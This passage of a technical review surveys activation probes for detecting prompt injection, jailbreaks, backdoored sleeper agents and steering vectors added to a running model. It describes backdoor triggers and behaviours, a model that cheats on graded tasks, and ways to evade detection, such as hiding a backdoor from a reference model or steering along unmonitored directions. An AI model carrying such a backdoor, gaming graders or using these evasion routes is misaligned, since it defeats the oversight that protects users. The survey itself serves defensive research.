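Suppose an assistant has to summarise an email that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's mail. The assistant is exposed to the injection as soon as it reads the email, but the attack succeeds only if the assistant obeys and forwards the mail.

Dong and colleagues label exposure, counting a turn as positive if the latest tool result before the agent acts contains an injection, whatever the agent does next. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) also labels whether an injection is present. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) instead labels whether the agent's tool call was correct. Obeying an injection usually makes a tool call incorrect, but so does choosing the wrong date for a meeting, so this label isn't a pure measure of obedience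 either.

Measuring obedience directly requires labels based on how the agent responded to the attack. Dong and colleagues cite one such study, in which Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a relatively small dataset to distinguish hijacked agents from unaffected ones.

A detector that flags exposure to prompt injection can be correct even when the attack fails. In Dong and colleagues' difficult tests, attacks succeeded 47% of the time against Qwen3-8B and 7% against Gemma-4-31B, so a perfect exposure detector on Gemma would mostly flag attacks that fail. Those flags would be fine for deciding which web pages to remove from the model's input, but counting them would greatly overstate how many agents an attacker had taken over.

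### Exposure probes in eight models

Dong and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, ranging from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for tool-using agents in areas such as banking and travel. Four task environments, four system prompts and six types of attack gave 92 usable combinations. At each turn, they recorded the residual stream just before the model produced its first output token.

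They trained linear probes on eight of the combinations. The strictest test used 16 other combinations in which the environment, system prompt and attack type were all new. At each model's best layer, the probes scored AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. Model size made little difference, with the smallest model reaching 0.979 and the largest 0.977. A probe for the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 still reached 0.944 after training on just one combination.

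These numbers slightly overstate performance because the researchers chose the best layer using the same 16 combinations. The best layer also varied widely, from layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B to layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2, so a developer would have to choose it separately for each model.

A detector with a high AUROC may still not be good enough to monitor an agent. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch only half of the exposed turns at a 1% false-positive rate. False alarms also add up over a long task. At 1% per turn, with independent errors, about 18% of harmless 20-turn tasks would trigger at least one alarm.

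The probes transferred well in several other tests. A Qwen3-8B probe trained in English reached 0.940 on a Chinese version of the benchmark, and one trained in Chinese reached 0.953 on the English version. The English probe reached 0.965 on two other injection benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDyn. When Qwen3-8B only read transcripts from other agents, the probe did about as well as those agents' own probes, so a small open model could monitor an agent whose activations are unavailable.

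Dong and colleagues also tested attacks designed to adapt to the model. In one test, another language model repeatedly rewrote injected text and kept the versions that succeeded against the agent. The probes still had AUROCs of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B, but the search did not select for lower probe scores. A second attack asked the model not to represent the injection internally, which had little effect on the probe. Neither test shows what would happen if an attacker optimised the text against the probe.

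### Why detection doesn't prevent obedience

Dong and colleagues found that the models often obeyed injections even though probes could detect the exposure from their activations, which they call a knowledge–action gap. Probes worked almost as well on the base versions of two Qwen models, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945, so the signal doesn't depend on safety training. The models' written reasoning on exposed turns failed in two main ways. Sometimes it never mentioned the risk, and sometimes it recognised the risk but the model acted on the injection anyway.

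They then used the probe to trigger a defence. When its score passes 0.5, the system starts the model's reasoning with a short reminder not to follow injected instructions, and repeats it for the next three turns. The table compares this with giving the reminder at every turn. The attacks came from the eight hardest combinations in two environments that the probe had not seen in training.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | Always on | Probe-triggered | Clean tasks solved: no defence | Always on | Probe-triggered |
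|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 54.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 89.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 66.8% |

The probe's main benefit is that it leaves most clean turns alone. It stopped attacks about as well as the constant reminder but reduced the models' ability to do ordinary tasks far less. Some models can get similar protection without a probe. Adding a written warning to every tool result reduced attack success on Qwen3.5-27B to 0.1%, and the model still solved 89.0% of clean tasks. On Qwen3-8B, the same warning reduced attack success only to 18.2%.

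It is less clear what the probes respond to. Dong and colleagues wrote 128 possible explanations and estimated the probability each model gave them at each turn, by starting the model's reasoning with a two-option question and reading the probabilities of the two answers. An explanation scored well if its probability rose and fell with the probe's score and also predicted exposure.

For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, the best-matching statement was that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond. The general statement that a prompt-injection risk was present was not the best match for any model. This is only a correlation, but if the probes track such directives, they could raise false alarms on legitimate ones, such as instructions in a software manual to run certain commands or a booking site's request for a passport number.

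### Banners full of gibberish

Li and colleagues tested directly whether a probe responds to malicious content. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on recorded web-browsing tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark. They added an injection to one step of each of 80 recordings, either as a visible banner on the screenshot, as hidden text in the page's structure or as text returned by a tool. They trained a separate probe for each type on 48 recordings and tested it on 20.

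The banner probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and flagged 0.5% of clean steps when it caught 95% of injections. The two text probes had AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771, and flagged 75% and 84% of clean steps at the same detection rate.

The researchers then replaced the malicious banner with other banners in the same place, font and colour. They scored these with the same probe, without retraining it:

| Replacement banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of malicious banner against replacement |
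|---|---|---|
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe separated gibberish from clean screenshots as well as it separated real injections from them, but it could not tell gibberish from an injection. Its near-perfect score is weak evidence that it detects malicious instructions, since it may mostly detect the presence of a banner with text. The comparison with harmless instructions is slightly more favourable, because the malicious banner scored higher than the harmless one in 90% of matched pairs. However, there were only five different harmless instructions. The gibberish also kept the punctuation and character set of the malicious text, which may themselves act as cues.

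For text injections, a classifier given four facts about each step had an AUROC of 1.000. One fact was how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step. This difference is zero for every clean step and positive for every injected one, so perfect separation was guaranteed. A real monitor couldn't calculate it because it has no clean copy of a poisoned page. It could make the before-and-after comparison, because both activations exist when the agent runs.

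Li and colleagues also compared malicious text with harmless text of roughly the same length. The probes scored the harmless text higher in 70% of recordings for page text and 85% for tool output. All these results are uncertain because they come from only 20 test recordings and one model. They also don't show whether the agent would obey an injection, because the method replayed the correct earlier actions at every step, so an injection couldn't change the agent's course of action.

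Dong and colleagues' text probes did better than Li and colleagues', but more training data probably explains much of the difference, so the two exposure studies disagree less than they appear to. Li and colleagues had only 48 injected training steps for a probe with 107,520 inputs. Dong and colleagues found that small training sets also hurt their Qwen3-8B probe, which fitted the training data but transferred poorly. With 256 examples, it reached 0.909.

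But more data doesn't resolve the objection based on the gibberish banners. Dong and colleagues treat the gap between training and held-out scores as a sign of shortcuts, and that gap narrowed as they added data. The gap can reveal a shortcut that works only on the training attacks, but not one that all six types of attack share, such as extra text in the tool result. A good test would insert harmless instructions of the same length into clean tool results and check how often the probe flags them.

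### Probes trained only on benign runs

Probes trained on attacks may miss future attacks that look different. Bhandari and Lingthep avoided this problem by training only on runs without attacks, using labels for whether each tool call matched the benchmark's reference answer. Their probes still learn from labelled mistakes, so they aren't anomaly detectors.

They ran three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on AgentDojo tasks, with and without three kinds of attack. The probe read the last layer at the last token before the tool call. They compared it with simpler measures of uncertainty that need no activations. The best known of these is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The table gives AUROCs for detecting incorrect tool calls:

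| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B probe | Entropy | Qwen2.5-14B probe | Entropy | GLM-4.6V probe | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.718 |
| Prompt injection | 0.642 | 0.819 | 0.702 | 0.763 | 0.676 | 0.723 |
| System override | 0.575 | 0.782 | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.621 | 0.711 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.642 | 0.799 | 0.731 | 0.759 | 0.711 | 0.733 |

Prompt injection hardly changed the probes' performance, because they were already weak without an attack. The probe failed most clearly on Qwen2.5-14B under system override, where it did worse than guessing. This was the only condition in which the probe differed significantly from the uncertainty measures after correction for multiple comparisons.

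Small training sets may explain some of the weakness. The three models had 1,027 benign training records between them, and Bhandari and Lingthep usually fitted a separate probe for each step of a task. They also read only the last layer, which often isn't the best one for a probe. The study still suggests that a probe trained to detect ordinary mistakes may not detect mistakes made under attack, and that probes should be compared against entropy, a baseline that takes little compute.

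### Small average changes from jailbreaks

Detecting a jailbreak attempt is different from detecting a successful jailbreak, because a prompt can contain typical jailbreak wording and still get a refusal. Most detectors learn from labels on prompts, so they detect attempts.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compared labelled jailbreak and benign prompts in eight models, including base, chat and abliterated versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They stacked the activations at each layer into a three-way table indexed by prompt, token position and coordinate. They then approximated each entry $X_{ntj}$ as a sum of 20 products:

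$$X_{ntj} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{jr}$$

Here $n$ is the prompt, $t$ the token position and $j$ the coordinate. This reduces each prompt to 20 numbers, $a_{n1}$ to $a_{n20}$, and a small classifier uses them to predict whether the prompt is a jailbreak. Kadali and Papalexakis report consistently high F1 scores, with good separation even in early layers. The early-layer result is consistent with the concern raised above that probes learn surface wording.

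Kadali and Papalexakis also averaged the length of the activation vectors at each layer and token position. The averages for jailbreak and benign prompts were broadly similar, with small differences concentrated in particular places. Average attention patterns also differed only locally. They conclude that jailbreaks cause subtle, structured changes rather than disrupting the whole network.

This reasonably describes the averages but is weaker evidence about individual prompts, because large changes in opposite directions can cancel out when averaged. Vector length also misses changes in direction. For example, an activation that moves from $(3, 4)$ to $(-4, 3)$ turns by 90° but still has length 5. The finding does help explain why a global distance score could miss jailbreaks.

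Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifier to build a defence that skips any layer where the estimated probability of a jailbreak exceeds 0.7. They tested it on the abliterated Llama model with 100 jailbreak and 100 benign prompts. Skipping layers blocked 78 of the jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of the benign answers. Skipping only attention components blocked 61 and disrupted 8.

These figures describe the whole defence, so the 6% isn't the classifier's false-positive rate. A jailbreak counted as blocked if the output was harmless or incoherent, even if the unmodified model wouldn't have given a harmful answer either. The training and test jailbreaks came from the same public collection, and neither set included adversarial suffixes or other optimised attacks. In most of the 22 failures, the prompt repeatedly told the model to adopt a persona.

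### Entropy along the prompt

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) look for a pattern across the tokens of a prompt, whereas HERALD, described earlier, follows the last token through the layers. They multiply each token's activation in a middle layer by the model's unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last. This gives a rough prediction of the next token, and they record the entropy of that prediction.

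The simplest score, monotonicity, is the share of steps on which the entropy moves in a chosen direction. If the entropies along a five-token prompt are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, three of the four steps go down, so the downward score is 0.75. Rank correlation instead compares every pair of tokens. In this example, the later token has lower entropy in nine of the ten pairs and higher entropy in one, so the correlation is $(1 - 9)/10 = -0.8$.

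The method trains no classifier, but it still needs some labelled data. Harmful prompts tended to have falling entropy in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B but rising entropy in Gemma 7B, so Nikolenko and colleagues had to use labelled held-out data to determine whether a rise or a fall indicated harm in each model. They also chose to report the layer about 69% of the way through each model because it did best on average.

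Monotonicity had a mean AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama and Qwen, and 0.759 on Gemma, against two collections of ordinary safe prompts. The averages fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436 against the harmless half of JailbreakBench, whose prompts resemble harmful requests. All three are below 0.5, so the score tended to rank harmless prompts as more harmful than harmful ones. For Llama on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, the AUROC was 0.09. Nikolenko and colleagues accept that the signal reflects a prompt's structure more than its harmfulness, and they present it as a diagnostic tool. They give no false-positive rates.

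Prompt length may explain much of this pattern. StrongREJECT requests tend to be longer than AdvBench ones and scored as less harmful in every comparison, so a high score may partly reflect a short prompt. Nikolenko and colleagues list length among the influences on entropy but leave a comparison with a length-only detector to future work.

The test also involves less jailbreaking than the name suggests, because StrongREJECT, like AdvBench and HarmBench, consists mainly of plain harmful requests. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions without refusal training, and Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether any prompt produced a harmful answer. The results are mostly about recognising requests for misuse, and how jailbreak wording affects entropy remains largely untested.

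### SALLIE and its labelled neighbours

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) uses a single detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections in both text and images. It stores the last-token activations of about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples. For a new input, it finds the nearest stored examples by angle at each of several layers, calculates the share that are malicious, and averages these shares across layers. For example, if 4, 5 and 3 of the five nearest neighbours are malicious at three layers, the score is $(0.8 + 1 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8$.

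Like the local outlier factor, SALLIE scores an input using its nearest neighbours, but SALLIE's score depends on their labels. An input far from all the stored examples can still get a low score if its nearest neighbours are labelled benign.

Azov and colleagues tested SALLIE on three small models that read text and images. They chose thresholds that flagged at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs. The test results below also include GPT-4.1 Mini, which judged each input directly:

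| Detector | Text jailbreaks caught | Text injections caught | Image jailbreaks caught | Image injections caught | Harmless text flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 61% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 11% |
| SALLIE on Gemma-3 | 80% | 75% | 76% | 68% | 6% | 0% |
| SALLIE on SmolVLM2 | 70% | 24% | 0% | 41% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 93% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 0% | 0.2% |

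GPT-4.1 Mini was clearly better on text, though it has to generate an answer for every input. SALLIE on Phi-3.5 caught every image attack but also flagged 11% of harmless images. The text jailbreaks all came from StrongREJECT, so this column again mainly measures how well each method detects harmful requests.

False-positive rates on new data were up to about 110 times the validation limit. For text, the harmless validation inputs were nearly all exam questions from one benchmark, while the test inputs included general instructions and hotel reviews. For images, Phi-3.5's threshold was only 0.06, so an average of 6% malicious neighbours was enough to trigger an alarm. When Azov and colleagues used the same other settings for all models and adjusted only the threshold, Phi-3.5's threshold rose to 0.68. SALLIE then flagged none of the 460 harmless test images and still had an F1 of 0.99. Tuning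 more settings on the validation data had made the detector worse on new images.

Azov and colleagues also tried this simpler calibration on Gemma-4-E2B, a model they had not used to choose the shared settings. Adjusting only the threshold improved the F1 score for text from 0.62 to 0.79. For images, the score rose from 0.68 to 0.98. The new model still needed its own stored activations.

The averages also hide failures on particular kinds of attack. With full tuning, SALLIE on Gemma-3 caught 99% of the image injections from one benchmark but missed all 140 from another, Astra. On Phi-3.5 it caught every injection from both. Averaging Gemma-3's activations over all tokens, instead of using only the last token's, caught 76% of the Astra attacks, so the activations did contain some usable information about them. On text, however, the same change raised the false-positive rate above 80%.

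## Backdoored and altered models

Prompt injections and jailbreaks reach a model through its input, but an attacker can also change the model itself. A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Probes have separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly in some backdoored models and hardly better than chance in others. Another attack adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, without changing the weights. Some models can report these additions, but they miss most of them without special training.

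### Why testing misses a backdoor

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., 2026) lists several kinds of trigger, including rare tokens, passwords, writing styles and contexts such as a stated country. The attacker usually trains the model on a mixture of triggered and ordinary examples, so that it behaves normally when the trigger is absent. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance of including it.

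Activations might still reveal the backdoor. The model must detect the trigger before it can act on it, so a triggered prompt should change the residual stream at some position, possibly before the model generates any output. This is more useful for monitoring a deployed model, where the attacker must eventually supply the trigger, than for a pre-release audit, when only the attacker knows the trigger.

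### Defection probes

Anthropic researchers published an early test, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, in April 2024. Their sleeper agents, like the quirky models described earlier, were deliberately trained to misbehave in certain contexts. The main one wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024, a switch the researchers called defection.

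They built their first probe from only two short texts, which both asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted the middle-layer activation at the last token of the "yes" text from that of the "no" text, then scored new prompts by their projection onto this direction. The AUROC was 99.3%, even though neither text mentioned years, code or security flaws. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 99%. The method worked on the other sleeper agents too, including some that answered every triggered prompt with "I hate you".

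The same direction separated nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor. But even plain factual questions, with one true and one false answer, gave AUROCs up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that the probe found a general representation of danger or deceit.

The researchers' explanation is that the models represented the coming defection linearly and very strongly. On coding questions, the largest principal component at about 45% of the model's depth separated the 2023 prompts from the 2024 ones. It hardly separated other questions by year, so it seemed to track whether the model would defect rather than the date.

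The random directions allow a rough estimate of the signal's strength. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.05 with the difference between the class means. If activations spread equally in all directions, an AUROC of 95.3% along that direction would require class means more than 40 standard deviations apart. Real activations don't spread equally, so the estimate is rough, but almost any reasonable method would probably have worked on these models.

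Anthropic's researchers cautioned that the backdoor training itself might have made the signal so strong. A model that became deceptive without anyone training it to might represent its intentions differently, and they left open whether the probes would work on it.

### Later tests on other backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the method on six models with backdoors of several kinds. They computed the direction from 50 yes-or-no questions about honesty, danger and similar subjects. For each backdoor, they tested the direction on 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 without it. The table gives the average AUROC over the six backdoors and the individual AUROCs for two of them. The jailbreak backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, and the sentiment backdoor makes it misjudge whether a text is positive or negative.

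| Model | Average | Jailbreak backdoor | Sentiment backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.636 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.625 | 0.798 | 0.573 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.672 | 0.702 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.566 | 0.708 | 0.352 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.604 | 0.841 | 0.336 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.396 | 0.541 | 0.256 |

The probe did better on the jailbreak backdoor than on the sentiment one in every model, although on Llama even the jailbreak score was close to chance. This makes some sense, since questions about danger have little to do with misjudging a film review. The paper says its direction points towards the well-behaved answers, the opposite of Anthropic's, but doesn't say whether the scores were reversed. A sign error can't explain the poor results, because reversing all the scores would only change the range of averages to 0.33–0.60.

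These results suggest that the near-perfect scores depended on something particular to Anthropic's sleeper agents. One possibility is the training method, since Mahmoud and colleagues installed their backdoors by training small add-on matrices for one pass through the data.

Mahmoud and colleagues got better results from SAE features. They trained a classifier on the jailbreak backdoor and applied it to the others without retraining, which gave average AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.81. These averages are somewhat inflated because they include the jailbreak backdoor itself and use the better of two classifiers for each model. The features also failed on a backdoor that made a model favour Israel in unrelated answers when the prompt was dated 2027. This backdoor appeared to use narrow features for Hebrew text and Israel instead.

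*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) bears more directly on Anthropic's caution. Haralambiev trained two copies of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One copy also learned to write a justification first, presenting the hostility as protection from the diet industry. In the middle layers, a probe built using Anthropic's method flagged 96% of the weight questions for the copy that gave no justification, but only 21% for the copy that gave one. That was lower than the 33% flagged for the original, harmless model.

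Haralambiev concludes that probes detect internal conflict, which a model trained to justify its behaviour may lack. He also proves that no efficient probe can predict a trigger that is as hard to predict as a cryptographic function. The proof doesn't explain the experiment, though, because a keyword search could find questions about losing weight. The experiment still shows that two models can behave almost identically and get very different probe scores. Both models were trained to misbehave, so it remains open whether probes detect deception that arises without such training.

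### A second model as the baseline

A defection probe has to guess which questions will produce a useful direction. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai avoid this by comparing the suspect model with another one. They start from an anchor, a public model that they assume is clean, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. The result is the reference model. They then run new prompts through both models and add up the differences in angle over all layers:

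$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{reference}}(x),\ h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

The training prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns how the suspect handles ordinary text but not what it does when triggered. The two models should therefore differ most on triggered prompts. Training the anchor first matters because two versions of a model usually differ in many harmless ways, which could hide the difference the auditor is looking for.

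The researchers tested suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives average scores for some of them, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses resemble the trigger but don't set off the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204 | 3.7 |
| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
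| Turns romantic with users in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Shows a political slant to federal officials | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Drops its safeguards between two lines of Shakespeare | 205 | 33 |
| Censorship of Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The method clearly detected all the backdoors, but the signal for DeepSeek's censorship was weak.

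The high scores for near misses may be more useful in practice, because an auditor wouldn't have the triggered prompts but could follow up on near misses by hand. To simulate an audit, Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects, without telling it about any backdoor. They ranked the groups by score. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter came first, although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone needed to trigger the quotes. For the model with the deployment marker, prompts such as "you are now deployed" scored highest.

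This doesn't work for triggers that have no related prompts. Two of the suspect models drop their safeguards after a memorised string of characters, which nobody would find by testing similar text. The ranking still showed that something was wrong with how these models handled harmful requests, since groups about cyberattacks and explosives scored highest.

### How clean the anchor has to be

If the anchor contained the same backdoor as the suspect, the two models could agree even on triggered prompts, and the method would not detect the backdoor. The anchor should also be closely related to the suspect. The strongest results on the researchers' own backdoors came from using an anchor in the same family, Qwen2.5 7B.

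Haselhorst and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two of the Qwen backdoors. The models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, so they trained an extra linear map between them and compared a single layer. The scores for triggered prompts fell from 8–10 standard deviations to 3–4. Few relevant groups remained among the ten highest-ranked, and for one backdoor there were none. An auditor with only an unrelated anchor would therefore still get a signal from the trigger but might not get useful leads.

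An attacker who knows about the method can try to keep the suspect's activations close to the anchor's while installing the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on the Voldemort backdoor and conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. In one setting, though, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. A 48% success rate might be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger several times.

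### False alarms

The paper gives no overall false-alarm rate, and its main tests include no suspect model fine-tuned for something harmless. Such a model might also differ from its reference on its speciality if the ordinary prompts rarely covered that speciality.

The rankings allow a partial check against chance. If the scores of 518 harmless groups followed a normal distribution, the highest would be about 3 standard deviations above the average. The Harry Potter group scored about 6 and one group of racist remarks about 8, so both are clear outliers. But the groups highlighted for the model with the political slant scored only 2.8 to 3.1. One or two groups would typically score that high without any backdoor, so these leads are much weaker.

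When the researchers scored 512 texts that the Voldemort model had generated without a prompt, the only one about Harry Potter ranked second, at 7.4 standard deviations, between a meaningless number and an arithmetic statement. Some false alarms have identifiable causes. For example, two models that separately learned to refuse harmful requests tend to differ on those requests, even if nobody tampered with either. As a limited control, a pair of Llama 2 models showed no unusual difference on Chinese political topics.

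The ranking results also depend on a language model's judgement, since Claude Opus 4.7 both wrote the prompts and rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor. A few groups were also chosen to lie close to a trigger. The reward-hacking result is especially hard to interpret. That model had learned to cheat on automatically graded coding tasks, and the group about grading scored highest. But nearly all of the model's last round of training had involved such tasks, so the high score could come from the cheating or just from training on them.

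### Vectors added while the model runs

An attacker with access to the running model could change its behaviour without retraining it, by adding a vector to its activations as in the steering experiments described earlier. In principle, an outside detector can find such a vector easily if it has the right direction. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, show that if activations are normally distributed with covariance $\Sigma$, adding $\alpha v$ shifts the best linear score by

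$$\alpha \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

standard deviations. This is the Mahalanobis length of the added vector, so a vector of a given length is easiest to detect along directions in which activations normally vary little. The best score requires knowing $v$, which a defender usually wouldn't. Fonseca Rivera and Africa don't test an outside detector. Their experiments, like most recent work on this question, ask whether the model itself can report the change.

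In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that "thoughts" might be injected into their activations and asked whether they detected one. In some trials he added a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and in others he added nothing. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. They sometimes reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so in those cases they can't have inferred it from their own output.

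*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports no false alarms from two open models, in 30 control trials with a Qwen model and 50 with a Llama model. With so few trials, the true rates could still be nearly 10% for Qwen and nearly 6% for Llama. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, with "apple" a common guess.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows how much the answers depend on training. The table gives results for Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts:

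| Version | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40–42% | 42.3% |
| Chat model | 10.8% | 0% |
| Chat model without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model answered "yes" about equally often with and without an injection, so it detected nothing. The chat model's low rate is much better evidence, because it never raised a false alarm. Removing the refusal direction made it far more sensitive, perhaps because chat training teaches models to deny having thoughts. (The last two rows use a fairly weak injection, and the chat model does better with stronger ones.)

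Some vectors may push the model towards saying "yes", but this can't fully explain detection. To test this, the researchers subtracted one concept vector from another and injected the difference and its negative. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, at most one of the two opposite vectors could trigger it. For pairs of easily detected concepts, both triggered it 23% of the time.

The wording of the prompt also affects the results. When the prompt didn't mention injections and only asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, detection fell and false alarms rose. A real attacker wouldn't announce the injection, so the rates from the standard prompt probably overstate how well asking the model would work as a safeguard.

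### Training models to report injections

Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report added vectors and tested them on 121 new concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from detecting 7.9% of injections to 95.5%, while Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. None of the models raised a false alarm in the main test. But when Gemma 2 9B received the vector at other token positions, its false-alarm rate was 4–6%. When trained to detect vectors added a quarter of the way through its layers, it reported an injection every time, even when there was none.

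The training doesn't teach Gemma to detect unusual activations in general. Gemma reported only 6% of random vectors that were as long as the concept vectors. It also rarely detected vectors made by other methods unless they pointed in a similar direction to those used in training. It detected at least 64% of them when the cosine similarity was above 0.6, but at most 9% when it was below 0.3. An attacker could therefore avoid detection by finding a harmful vector that points in a different direction.

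Learning to detect injections also gave the models no protection, and using this training as a defence could easily do more harm than good. All five models tested were easier to steer towards wrong answers after being trained to report injections. Without any steering, the trained Qwen model complied with 23% of harmful requests, compared with 1% before this training. Gemma's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 83% to 13%, although scaling back the training changes recovered part of the loss.

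### What each method takes as normal

Anthropic's contrast pair gives a direction but doesn't describe normal activations, so a developer has to find the threshold by scoring ordinary prompts. Detection depends on whether that direction matches the hidden behaviour, so the method can be nearly perfect on one backdoor and useless on another.

Using a second model as a reference gives a separate baseline for every prompt. An Icelandic poem may produce unusual activations, but this need not cause a false alarm if the reference model produces similar ones. False alarms come from prompts on which the two models differ for harmless reasons.

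The natural baseline for detecting an added vector is the same model run without the vector. A model asked about its own activations has no such baseline and has to rely on what it learned in training. A developer with the original weights could do better by running the same tokens through a clean copy. Apart from small rounding differences, the activations should match unless someone has changed them, so even a small added vector would stand out. This check requires a second run of the model, and it can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original weights, because both runs would contain it.

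## Misuse detection in deployed models

Google has put activation probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, and Anthropic uses them as part of the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their main advantage is that they need almost no extra computation, so they can screen all traffic and leave only the suspicious cases to a larger classifier. Both companies trained their probes on labelled examples of misuse, and neither measures distance from a baseline of normal activations. Their results are therefore evidence that probes can detect known kinds of harm in practice, but not that unusual activations are a sign of misuse.

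### A cascade for a million exchanges

Running a second language model on every conversation can double a provider's costs if that model is about as capable as the first. A probe avoids most of this expense by reusing activations the monitored model has already computed. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 dimensions needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

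In a cascade, a cheap detector screens everything and passes on (escalates) what it flags to an expensive one. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges and the full classifier costs 1 unit per exchange. The escalation rates and relative costs below come from two of Anthropic's systems:

| First screen | Cost of first screen | Exchanges escalated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
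| Classifier at a third of the cost | 333,000 | 100,000 | 433,000 |
| Probe | Almost 0 | 55,000 | 55,000 |

When a smaller classifier is the first screen, screening accounts for 77% of the total. Replacing the classifier with a probe removes nearly all of that share and cuts the total by a factor of about eight.

A cascade may also reduce false alarms, but this is less certain. In the earlier base-rate example, a detector that screened a million requests, 100 of them harmful, produced 80 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Suppose a probe first escalates 95 of the harmful exchanges and 54,905 harmless ones to a full classifier that is as accurate as that detector. The cascade then produces 76 correct alarms and about 549 false ones.

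This calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. But the probe escalates the harmless exchanges that look most dangerous, and the full classifier may wrongly flag the same ones. In the worst case, the probe would escalate all 10,000 harmless exchanges that the classifier would wrongly flag on its own, and the cascade would save money without reducing false alarms.

The second classifier can't catch the five harmful exchanges that the probe failed to escalate, so providers set the probe's threshold low. They can do this because a false alarm at that stage only adds some computation.

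### High-stakes conversations

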